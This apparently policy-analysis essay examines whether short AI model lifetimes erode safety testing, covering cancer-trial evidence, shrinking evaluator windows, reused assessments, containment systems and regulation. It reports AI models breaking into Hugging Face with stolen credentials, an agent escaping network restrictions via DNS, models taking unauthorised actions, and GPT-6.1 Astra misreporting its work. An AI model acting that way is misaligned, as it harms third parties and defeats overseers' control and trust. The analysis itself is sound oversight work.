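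The pattern could have other causes, such as early cancers being harder to treat with drugs. The researchers therefore looked at leukaemias and lymphomas, for which regulators accept blood counts as evidence that a drug works. Blood counts are a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement that stands in for survival, so a company can finish a trial without waiting to see how long patients live. These cancers had about 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate, and the number of trials did not fall as survival rose. Where patients died quickly, so that using blood counts saved little time, blood cancers had about as many trials as the others. This makes it less likely that blood cancers have more trials simply because they are easier to study.

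Society also prefers treatments that arrive sooner, so Budish and colleagues compared companies with public funders. Both groups ran fewer trials where survival was longer, but the drop was steeper for companies. Almost all of the roughly 120 trials that lasted more than 20 years and had a known sponsor were publicly funded, and the few exceptions were probably typing errors in the registry. An extra year's wait before a drug could go on sale reduced research by an estimated 7% to 23%. Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because the longer waits reduced research.

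This is strong evidence that companies avoid products that take long to test, but it has gaps. The registry didn't record the sponsor for about half the trials, and Budish and colleagues can't separate the effect of patents from that of impatient managers. Barker, in *Biases in Characterization of Oncology Trials for Policy Decisions*, objects that the registry contains only trials with National Cancer Institute sponsorship and misrepresents cancer research as a whole, which could distort the comparison between companies and public funders. But Barker did not test whether companies avoid cancers with long survival. Only 2.3% of the industry-sponsored trials in his own data, from a larger registry, were for prevention, which fits the original finding.

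*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* found that companies mainly sponsor trials for breast, lung, prostate and bowel cancer, three of which have high survival rates even at stage III. This seems to conflict with the result from Budish and colleagues. However, these cancers are also common, so drugs for them have many potential buyers, and Budish and colleagues had allowed for market size.

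### Would AI developers drop tests instead of models?

A drug company can't sell a new drug in the US until regulators accept its trials. If the trials would take too long, the company can wait or give up the drug. An AI developer that largely sets its own standard can also release the model after a shorter test.

Doing less safety work would be tempting, because dropping a model costs far more than testing it. In early 2026, Anthropic earned about a hundred times as much from each release as the $26 million guess for its safety cost, so it would be unlikely to abandon a model to save on tests. *Comparing AI Labs and Pharmaceutical Companies*, a blog post by mxschons, a physician who has worked on clinical trials, estimates that drug companies spend 50% to 90% of their development costs on safety and quality, while AI companies spend a low single-digit percentage. The drug figure is high,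 since it includes candidates that failed and trials of whether drugs work. Even so, testing is a large enough share of costs to decide whether a company develops a drug, but not whether a large AI developer builds a model.

The cancer evidence also concerns time. Budish and colleagues compared products that took longer or shorter to bring to market, and did not test what happens when trials become more expensive but no slower. If AI developers behave the same way, they would avoid slow tests before expensive ones. For example, they would be more likely to skip an eight-week laboratory trial that holds up a release than an automated test that costs $1 million and finishes overnight.

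Drug companies shorten tests when the rules let them. According to *Drugs, cancer and end-of-life care*, regulators in the US and Europe have since the mid-1990s let companies win early approval for cancer drugs using surrogate endpoints that nobody has shown to predict survival. *Cancer medicines* argues that companies, which now largely design the trials, favour whichever endpoints get a drug to market fastest, whether or not those endpoints are valid. *Randomized Controlled Trials in Lung, Gastrointestinal, and Breast Cancers* found that half of lung cancer trials used survival as their main measure, but only 12% of breast cancer trials did. Breast cancer patients usually live longer, so measuring their survival takes longer, although medical differences between the diseases may also explain part of the gap.

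Shorter tests are not always worse. Blood counts predict survival well enough that doctors and regulators trust them, and Budish and colleagues find that patients with blood cancers gained from the extra research. The AI equivalent would be a quick test that reliably predicts the result of a slow one. Written biology tests do not yet do this. They overstated how much mid-2025 models would help a beginner in the laboratory. That error leads to too much caution, but a quick test that models can recognise as a test could lead to too little.

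The comparison with drugs could fail for several reasons. A drug company can lose nearly all its profit from a drug when the patent ends, whereas most customers of an AI developer move on to its next model. The old model also keeps earning during a delay. AI developers can start some tests on early versions before training ends, whereas a drug company can't start its trials until it has a drug. Slow testing therefore hurts an AI developer less, which makes the developer less likely to drop tests.

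Another difference between drugs and AI models makes AI developers more likely to drop tests. A drug company needs trials to show that its drug works, because patients can't easily tell for themselves. AI customers can try a model and see whether it is useful, so a developer can sell it without safety tests.

If governments or customers fixed the standard, AI developers would have the same choice as drug companies, and might delay or abandon models instead of doing less safety work. OpenAI largely sets its own standard and still withheld GPT-6.1 Astra over its behaviour, but it already had the bad results by then. A developer deciding whether to start a slow test has to weigh a delay that is certain against a problem that may not exist.

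## What developers did with safety work from 2023 to 2026

In February 2025, as Anthropic was about to release Claude 3.7 Sonnet, members of its safety team warned Amodei that the model might help someone make a biological weapon. Rivals were rushing to release their own models, and he was closing an investment round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), a Spanish-language summary of Bloomberg's reporting, he postponed the release so the team could run more tests. After a delay of nearly a week, which Amodei called painful, the team concluded that the model was less capable than it had feared, and Anthropic released it.

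Anthropic waited only briefly, but it did so because of a suspicion, and under pressure that should make developers skip tests if premise 4 is right. Professional model testers have described developers giving in to that pressure.

### Days where GPT-4 had six months

The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving evaluators only days with its most powerful new models, sometimes less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4, released in 2023. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, which summarises the report, quotes an unnamed current tester who called the change reckless. Some researchers inside OpenAI said that the company no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, complained that no law required developers to tell the public what their models could do.

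OpenAI replied that it still put safety first, citing its automated tools and its tests of nearly finished models. In City AM's account, it did not deny that the testing window had shrunk. The reply is reasonable for tests that a computer can run overnight, but weaker for tests that need experts to work with a model for weeks. An outside tester who gets the model a few days before release also gains nothing from OpenAI starting its own tests earlier.

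GPT-4 is an awkward baseline, though, because it was a new model generation, whereas many later releases were point releases on an already-tested base model. GPT-4 also led Epoch AI's index about six times as long as GPT-5, which came out four months after the Financial Times report. If testing time had shrunk in the same proportion, six months would have become one month. A fall from six months to a week is more than four times as steep. Shorter model life could still explain the whole fall if slow tests stop being worth doing below some length of life, but other causes probably contributed too.

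In July 2026 some testers made the same complaint about developers in general, telling Axios that they had days to study a model where they used to have weeks. Axios named neither the testers nor the developers they meant, and published no developer's reply on the subject. Two reports fifteen months apart, both based largely on anonymous testers, make it likely that short testing periods are common, but they do not establish how common, or whether the periods shortened further between the two reports.

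Saving money is probably not why a developer of Anthropic's size would cap how much testers can use an unreleased model, because tests cost very little compared with what Anthropic earns from a release. The developer might have too few machines running the new model, want to limit who can probe it, or have no senior person who has made the testers a priority.

### The system card that OpenAI left out

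In April 2025 OpenAI also released GPT-4.1, a model for software developers, without a system card. The company told the news site TechCrunch that the model would not get a separate card because it was not a frontier model. OpenAI itself decides which models count as frontier models, so by this reasoning it could skip the card for any release it ranked lower.

But leaving out a card saves little, because a developer that wants to know how its model behaves still has to run the tests and interpret the results. The missing card is therefore good evidence that OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4.1, but only weak evidence that it tested the model less.

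OpenAI has since released models faster, and even its small updates of October 2026 came with a system card or an addendum. This suggests that shorter model lifetimes were not making OpenAI cut its safety documentation, since small updates should have been the first to lose their cards. SB 53, a 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish safety information about new frontier models, may partly explain why OpenAI now publishes these documents.

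### After the breach at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their safety. The models used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw in Hugging Face's servers, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused some training of its latest models for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned training run until the end of the month. In September it paused training of its most capable models again, after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's research chief has said that the company moved 5% to 10% of its computing power to safety work. The same share of Anthropic's estimated spending on computing for training, research and internal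 use in the first half of 2026 would be about $300 million to $590 million, which is two to four times the generous guess for the safety cost of Anthropic's six releases in that period.

Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own, which it reported in late July, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and assigned pretraining researchers to safeguards and security. Product teams stopped developing new features, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Axios also reported that both companies were slowing some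 work but that neither was stopping.

These pauses are weak evidence for or against the argument about model lifetimes, because the breach happened before the models involved had earned anything. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued in a post quoted by Axios that public release is no longer the important barrier, because a misaligned model can do harm during training or internal testing. A developer has as much reason to prevent that harm whether its models sell for two months or two years. Both companies may have spent heavily on containment in 2026 and still had less and less reason to test how the public might misuse a model that they would soon replace.

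GPT-6.1 Astra is closer to the kind of case premise 4 concerns, because OpenAI had planned to sell it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal (as quoted by Mowshowitz) that the model had done worse than GPT-6 Astra in two ways. It was less honest with users about what it had and had not done. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and at times turned to outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

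Scrapping GPT-6.1 probably cost OpenAI much less than scrapping a whole generation would have. OpenAI said it hoped to use the same base model for further training, which would preserve the value of its spending on pretraining. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale, and GPT-6.2 Astra replaced it 75 days after GPT-6 Astra's release, at most about seven weeks later than GPT-6.1 would have. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the decision "normal course" because the model would not have been good for users. That is also a commercial reason, since customers can notice when a model lies about its work or oversteps its instructions. OpenAI might therefore have held the model back even if it had considered only its customers.

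### What Anthropic put off in November 2026

On 30 November 2026, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive also announced delays. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. He considers a complete halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but wants developers to go slowly enough for safety work to keep up.

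News reports differed on whether Anthropic had paused a model's training or its release. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) described a delay in training, despite its headline. A summary published with *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) called it a release delay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story carried by WPXI, mentioned only training.

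Anthropic had put off two things. The first was the pretraining of its next model, which it moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces Amodei's paragraph on this delay. In it, he writes that Anthropic had decided its alignment and security had to improve before it trained the next generation. He adds that no incident, and no credible concern about one, prompted the decision. He does not mention releases in that paragraph.

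Anthropic was also holding back the general release of new frontier models until it had better safeguards against misuse. CNN reported both measures in a story that Scripps News carried as *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The story quoted Amodei as saying that setbacks in launching models, both internally and commercially, had led to "costly delays". Reports differ on the scope of the hold, and Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* describes it as a postponement of some launches. Anthropic had put Fable 5.2 on general sale three weeks earlier, so the hold either began after that or covered other models.

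Holding back a finished model loses Anthropic sales immediately. Putting off pretraining loses none at first, because Anthropic can keep selling its existing models and point releases built on them. The loss comes later, when the next generation arrives late. In his notes to the essay, Amodei acknowledges that smaller-scale research continues and will recover part of the lost time but by no means all of it, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

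Amodei argues that a six-week delay is substantial when the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a developer leads by three months, six weeks is half of its lead. The delay looks smaller compared with Anthropic's own progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If Anthropic lost six full weeks of progress once in a year, it would still advance about 1.8 times as fast as it had the year before.

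Anthropic also shifted dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mainly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference (running models for users). It then began moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. At the $1 million a year per person assumed earlier, 100 people cost $50 million every six months, about 0.3% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. The work they no longer do on new models is probably worth much more. These jobs aren't tied to a single model, so the moves raise Anthropic's standing safety cost and show little about what it spends on each release.

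### Doubts about the delay

Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for pretraining or will see it begin. The company is the only source for both the plan and the change. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining other models and would have spent the next few weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a pause that was only for show.

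Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the delay. Its prospectus, filed five weeks before the essay, disclosed a pretraining delay of more than a month, which is very probably the same one. Because a company can be sued over false statements in a prospectus, even the sceptical Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something. The outside evaluators who now work inside Anthropic could check the dates if the company showed them its plans. But Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, writes that developers are not giving such evaluators the full access that employees have, partly because the developers have intellectual property to protect.

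The prospectus presented such delays less favorably than the essay did, warning that safety measures could slow the company relative to its rivals. In Mowshowitz's reading, it committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators but to no other slowing of development unless the whole industry joined in. A month later, Amodei presented a delay that Anthropic had undertaken alone. The difference may mostly reflect the audience, since companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus. Amodei also did not promise to repeat the delay. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that he describes Anthropic's voluntary measures, including a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve later ones, as experiments.

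Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. Tech Trenches cautions that MSCI, which compiles stock indexes, was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at that day's close, which forced index funds to buy the shares. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors liked the delay, but it also doesn't support the fear that a listed company can't afford one.

### Why testers get so little time

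Several things besides short commercial lifetimes could leave testers only days to examine a model. Competition between developers could do so even if models sold for years. Developers are also short of computing power and may not want to give it to outsiders. Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, told Axios that companies give testers access voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side". He thinks this is why testing windows are short, access is capped and tests are costly.

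All four causes predict short windows. They differ in what should make the windows longer or shorter:

| Cause | What should change testing time |
|---|---|
| Short commercial lifetimes | Of two equally novel models, the one that will sell for longer gets more testing |
| Rivalry | Testing shrinks when a rival is about to release and grows when the developer is well ahead |
| Scarce computing power | Testers can run more once the developer has more machines |
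| Testers' dependence | On the same model, a tester that the developer can't refuse gets more time than one it can |

There is some evidence for rivalry. In February 2026 Anthropic gave up a promise, made in 2023, that it would not train a model before it had sufficient safeguards ready. According to The Next Web, the new policy commits it only to matching its competitors' safety efforts. A company worried mainly about how long its models sell would have little reason to tie its safety standard to its rivals'. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) also blames competition, warning of a race to the bottom "spurred by commercial incentives", though a short selling life could be one of those incentives.

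After OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra, Mowshowitz judged that Anthropic had a clear lead with Claude Opus 5.5 and could hold off on further top models until the end of 2026, unless a rival caught up. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, but by its own account it tested them for longer than earlier models. Fable 5 had been the newest model in its line for 84 days, and Fable 5.1 for 69. Testing therefore grew while the selling life shrank, whereas shorter lifetimes alone would be expected to reduce testing. Weaker competition could explain the extra testing, because Anthropic was under less pressure. So could the incidents of the summer, which had given it new reasons to test. Its lead was also less secure than it looked, since OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol in October and Google was bringing out Gemini 4.

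A shortage of computing power explains limits on how many tests a group can run in a day better than it explains short testing periods, since a developer with too few machines could let testers run slowly for a month. The reported shift at OpenAI also suggests that the shortage partly reflects priorities, because a company that can set aside 5% to 10% of its computing power for safety after a breach could have set aside some of it before.

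Testers' dependence has the least direct evidence, because measuring it requires comparing different testers of the same model. One case that fits is OpenAI's limited first release of GPT-5.6, which the US government requested. METR and Apollo Research don't have the government's influence over developers. But a government might also get more time because its tests take longer or cover secret material, so this one case is weak evidence.

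Developers could make it much easier to tell why testers get so little time by adding a table to each system card with the date each tester got access, the limits on use and the release date. Suppose the UK's AI Security Institute had three weeks with a model and METR had five days with the same model. The model's selling life and competition between developers could not explain the difference, since both would be the same for the two testers. Meta would be a useful comparison between companies because it earns its money from advertising, so how long a model sells matters little to it. If Meta's testers also got only days, short selling lives would probably not be the main reason for short access.

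### Did it take incidents?

The delays that developers have announced, or that reporters have learned of, had different triggers.

| When | Developer | What it held back | For how long | Trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly a week | A warning from its safety team |
| February to June 2026 | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months | The model's hacking ability |
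| August 2026 | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models | Two weeks | The Hugging Face breach |
| Summer 2026 | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models | Several weeks | Two incidents |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until it had better safeguards | An agent that evaded internet restrictions |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | For good | Bad results in its own tests |
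| November 2026 | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks | None, according to Amodei |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters improve | Weak protection against misuse |

The longest completed delay came before the Hugging Face breach. In a post that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article hostile to Anthropic, gives the company's reason as the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. So a developer did not need an incident to make it wait. Anthropic kept selling other models in those months and its revenue grew quickly, so it could afford the delay, whatever it cost.

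By contrast, no developer in the table paused training for safety until its own models had caused trouble. All three training pauses in August and September came after an incident, and only the November delay is said to have had no such trigger. Even that delay is hard to separate from the summer's events, because a company that has recently found its models inside other people's systems could want better security without a new incident.

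Safety incidents did not always stop developers from announcing new models. Google disclosed on 18 September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal, that its Gemini model had hacked into three companies during a test in May. Twelve days later it announced Gemini 4 Argon, though it restricted access at first, according to 9to5Google's *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026).

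One explanation for the pauses is that incidents changed how much developers expected to lose. Late in September, Florida's attorney general asked a court to halt the development of ChatGPT until OpenAI had guardrails approved by a third party. The court might well refuse, but such an order would cause losses that outlast any one model. On this reading, developers underestimated the value of safety work until the breach, and would have made the same misjudgement even if models had longer lifetimes.

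Amodei describes recruiting as another reason to do safety work that does not depend on sales. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Mowshowitz worries that candidates may name whatever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about, which could mislead rivals about what matters to recruits. But researchers are scarce, so a developer that wants to hire them has some reason to keep up its safety work even on a model that will sell for only two months.

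Delays are also more likely than cuts to safety work to appear in the public record. A company can announce that it postponed a model and take credit for its caution, but news that it shortened a test usually comes from someone who asks not to be named. Delaying a model's sale also need not slow the developer's own use of it. In August, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for coding and other work and that it had no current plans to release, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

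Most of the 2026 measures also did not give outside testers more time. OpenAI and Anthropic stopped training runs, moved staff and held back models, but none of these steps requires giving METR a finished model three weeks earlier. The model that Anthropic plans to start pretraining in January will be a better test of whether the caution of 2026 has become routine, especially if nothing goes badly wrong before its release. Weeks of outside testing would suggest that it has, while a return to days would suggest that the caution depended on the incidents.

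## What can be reused, and when the rules require a fresh assessment

A short commercial lifetime matters less for safety work that a developer can reuse on its next model. A developer can build test suites, misuse filters, sandboxes and monitoring systems once and use them on later models. It can also reuse conclusions, such as a finding that a model gives novices too little help for them to make a weapon. Reusing a conclusion saves the time and cost of a new test, but the conclusion holds only if the new model resembles the old one in the ways that matter.

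Laws and company policies limit how long a developer can rely on earlier work. Some require a new assessment for each model, and others require one every few months. Which schedule applies largely determines whether faster releases make safety work more expensive.

### How a test wears out

OpenAI measures hacking ability partly with capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system and retrieve hidden text. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Enhances Defensive Models to Mitigate Cyber-Threats*, GPT-5 solved 27% of them in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 76% in November, closing two-thirds of the gap to a perfect score.

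The last quarter of the scale is also less useful than the rest. Suppose a model's odds of success (its chance of solving a challenge divided by its chance of failing) fairly measure its skill. These odds rose about 8.6-fold between the two models. The table shows the scores the next two models would get if their odds rose by the same factor each time.

| Model | Odds of success | Score | Gain in points |
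|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.37 | 27% | |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 3.2 | 76% | 49 |
| Hypothetical next model | 27 | 96.4% | 20 |
| Hypothetical model after that | 232 | 99.6% | 3 |

On a test of 100 challenges, the last step would mean about three more solved challenges, a difference that could easily be luck. Testers who clear a new model by comparing it with an older one would conclude that the two were about equally good at hacking, even though the new model had improved as much as GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did over GPT-5.

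A near-perfect score does not prove that a model is dangerous either, because real targets can be harder than exercises. The developer can pay for a harder test or assume the model is dangerous. In December 2025 OpenAI was planning as though its new models could pose a "high" risk, as Coulton (2025) reported in *OpenAI*, a short Bloomberg notice. With that assumption, OpenAI no longer needs to find out whether each model has crossed the High threshold. But it has to put strong safeguards on models that may not need them, and it loses sales when filters block harmless requests. It also still needs a test for the next threshold, Critical.

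The European Union's Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, partly rules out this shortcut. In a passage that METR quotes, signatories must sort risks into tiers based on what models can do, with at least one tier beyond the model's current abilities. Signatories therefore cannot place every model in the top tier. They have to keep defining a higher one, and they need a test that can detect when a model reaches it.

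### What OpenAI built once

After the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI rebuilt the systems in which it trains and tests its models. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the new systems, in which sandboxes restrict what a model can do, virtual machines separate each job from the computer it runs on, and network barriers cut the whole cluster off from the internet. These protections depend little on which model is inside, so OpenAI can reuse them to train the next one.

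OpenAI also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job from producing further output within 35 seconds of an order, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese-language summary of the same document. The control is part of the shared system that runs all the models, so research teams don't have to build their own.

These are standing costs, and shorter commercial lifetimes do not raise them. But a barrier that held one model may not hold a stronger one, so OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, cross security boundaries or contact other agents that the system should isolate them from. The agent that queried a public chatbot in September shows why this testing has to continue. It got out through a mistake in the settings of DNS, the system that translates web addresses into numbers, and the pause that followed lasted 11 days, ITHome reports.

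OpenAI relies on different protections as a model moves from research to use by its staff and then to customers. During training, when OpenAI knows least about how the model behaves, it depends mostly on sandboxes and monitoring. Later, when the model has wider access, the model's alignment and the controls in the product matter more. The model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The table shows which parts carry over and which recur, as inferred from OpenAI's description.

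| Protection | Carries over | Recurs with each model |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and network barriers | The whole system | Attempts by stronger models to break out |
| Control Room | The whole system | Very little |
| Monitoring | Software, alert procedures and investigators | Checks on how well monitors can follow the model, and computing power |
| Alignment | Training methods | The training itself, and evidence that it worked |
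| Safety reviews | The format and the reviewers | A review at each stage |

Monitoring is the least obvious of these. It adds an estimated 20% to the computing power it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Besides customers' use, OpenAI monitors models that use tools during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and during tests, which it pays for before the model earns anything. If a model's training and testing used $100 million of monitored computing, monitoring would add $20 million on top of the $26 million guess for everything else.

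Some of the monitoring software may also need rebuilding. OpenAI uses classifiers that read a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it runs. Activations differ between base models, so OpenAI probably has to retrain the classifiers for each generation. In its August account of the new measures, OpenAI wrote that it adapts its safeguards to each model's abilities, surroundings and level of risk.

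Shared equipment does less to shorten the wait for a release. OpenAI now requires a safety case (a structured, evidence-backed argument that a model is safe enough), and it concedes that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Each review covers a single model, so OpenAI cannot finish it before that model exists.

### When an old conclusion still applies

A developer that reuses a safety conclusion is arguing that the new model is safe enough because the old one was and the new one is no more dangerous. The argument fails if nobody checked the old model properly, if the comparison misses a dangerous ability, or if something else about the new model has changed.

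When two products share the same weights, results about what the model can do carry over in full. A point release is harder to judge, because the extra training may change some abilities a lot and others hardly at all. A developer that has trained a model to write better code should expect it to be better at hacking too. The developer could more reasonably keep its old finding about biological weapons after a quick check. Findings about behaviour are the riskiest to reuse, since further training can weaken refusals without making the model more capable.

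When OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, it relied partly on safety results from a near-final version of the model. It had run its standard tests of harmful requests on the released version, but its tests of dangerous abilities and the outside red-teaming had used the near-final one. OpenAI judged that the earlier results still applied, explaining that the base model was the same and that the later training had mostly improved how o1 followed instructions and formats.

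Critics objected that customers were getting a model that nobody had tested for dangerous abilities. An OpenAI engineer who posts under the name roon replied that progress was so fast that the company had to write more system cards. He added that the tests were meant to certify that models were not dangerous, not to measure ability strictly. This is a rare case of an insider giving the pace of releases as the reason for a shortcut in testing, though one informal post is weak evidence of a company's motives.

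His defence works when a model is far from the threshold. Suppose a score of 60 on some test would call for stronger safeguards. A change of a few points before release would not matter if the near-final version scored 30, but it might if that version scored 57. METR notes that OpenAI had already rated the preview version of o1 a medium risk for biological threats, because it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat, so the margin was not obviously wide.

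The error is harmless if the tested version is the more dangerous one, as was probably true of METR's early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2. A developer can also rerun a sample of the tests on the final version. If none of 300 harmful requests gets a harmful answer, the true failure rate is probably below 1% (the usual 95% upper limit is three divided by the number of requests). This check would catch a large change in refusals but miss a rare failure, and a 0.5% failure rate would still mean 5,000 harmful answers per million harmful requests.

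Reuse would be harder still if models kept learning after release, because the model in use would no longer be the one that was tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant whose weights change as users accept or reject its suggestions. Many people who argue with its refusals are legitimate security workers or annoyed programmers, and the assistant learns that giving in usually pleases them. After six months it refuses much less often than it did in testing, although nobody attacked it and the developer never decided to change it.

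Testing such a model more often would not fully solve the problem, because the model would also learn from the tests and might get better at passing them. The Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and automatically re-evaluating it when it exceeds those limits. It also hopes researchers will be able to check whether the internal mechanisms behind refusal survive each update, which should be cheaper than sampling the model's behaviour. Neither method is ready. The Initiative's January 2026 essay described continual learning in frontier models as some way off. If it came, developers would no longer have separate releases by which to count safety costs, and testing would become a running expense.

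### Safety debt

Safety debt is the accumulated gap between what a developer claims about its current model's safety and what anyone has checked on that model. It resembles technical debt, which programmers take on when they use a shortcut that someone will have to fix later. Every conclusion reused from an earlier model adds to the gap. The claims may still be true, but the developer has less and less reason to be sure of them.

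Small capability gains can add up across releases without triggering a full assessment, even when the developer checks each new model against the previous one. Suppose a developer fully assesses a model that scores 40% on a biology test, and would want stronger safeguards at 55%. It treats a new model as similar if the score is within four points of the previous model's. Its next four releases score 44%, 48%, 52% and 56%. Each one passes the comparison, so none gets a full assessment, even though the fourth scores above 55%.

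If the developer had compared each release with the last model it fully assessed, the second release would have failed because it scored eight points higher. This would have cost nothing extra, since the comparison uses the same scores. The debt depends more on how far the models' abilities have moved since the last full assessment than on the number of releases. A developer that splits one large improvement into four small ones builds up the same debt, but no single step looks large enough to prompt a full assessment.

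Reusing assessments saves enough money to tempt developers. If a full assessment costs $20 million and a quick comparison with an earlier model costs $4 million, a developer that fully assesses only every fourth model spends $32 million on four models. That averages $8 million per model, 60% less than assessing each one in full, but the developer sells three of the four on the basis of a quick comparison. Comparisons are even less reliable when the tests have become too easy, because two models that both score near 100% will look similar even if they differ.

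Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when one of those assumptions no longer holds, so that outdated findings don't go unnoticed. They point out that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep changing the model and the software around it, and people change how they use it.

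They would also time each check according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would look closely at governance and safety culture at regular intervals, review a company again after a major release or a serious incident, and leave fast-changing things like settings to continuous automated monitoring. This would be cheaper than repeating everything for each model. But it would need much deeper access than outsiders usually get, and Brundage and colleagues consider the top two of their four assurance levels not yet feasible.

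### Rules that apply to each model

Existing rules and policies already use several of these triggers.

| What sets off the work | Rule or policy |
|---|---|
| A new or substantially modified model | California's SB 53 transparency reports |
| A new model, with relief for similar ones | EU Code of Practice |
| A new model with strong cyber abilities | US order of June 2026 |
| Three months passing | SB 53 summaries of risk from internal use |
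| Six months passing | OpenAI's reviews of its EU model reports, and Anthropic's proposal for risk reports |
| A year passing | Illinois's audits, from 2028 |
| A new level of ability | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |

Under California's SB 53, a developer's main duty is to publish a transparency report by the day it deploys a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an old one (enacted text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. That total includes any further training added to an earlier model, so a point release can still exceed the threshold even if its own training was small. Giving outsiders access to a model mainly so that they can evaluate it does not count as deployment, so early access for testers does not trigger the reporting duty.

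Every frontier developer must publish basic facts such as the model's release date, supported languages and intended uses. Only large developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Anthropic's 2024 revenue of $386 million would have put it below that threshold. The law therefore requires very little of the developers for whom a fixed cost would be the greatest burden.

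Even for a large developer, the report itself is cheap, because a system card satisfies the requirement and OpenAI and Anthropic already publish those. The assessments are the expensive part, and the law lets each developer set their depth in its own framework. The developer must follow that framework, review it at least once a year, and publish any material change within 30 days with its reasons. It could therefore cut its testing for each model and still comply, as long as it changed its framework and published the change as required.

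The developer's framework also determines when a modification is "substantial". The law does not specify whether small changes count cumulatively, so a developer could release several modest updates, judge each one minor and never have to produce a new report. In practice, OpenAI has published a card or an addendum even for small updates. SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which gives developers some reason not to copy old claims into new documents. But the ban does not cover statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest judgement that two models were alike would probably be exempt.

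Under the EU Code of Practice, a developer can treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a reference model if the developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and knows of no other difference that would raise the risk. The new model must also score no higher on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences and small gains that add no material risk. The developer can then skip the independent outside evaluation that the code otherwise calls for.

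The reference model must have gone through the full process or been on the market before the code came out in 2025. In the biology example, the developer would have to keep comparing new releases with the model it had fully assessed. The rule has weaknesses because older models can serve as references without having gone through the full process, and because the comparison relies on quick benchmarks. If a benchmark is saturated, a much stronger model can match the old score.

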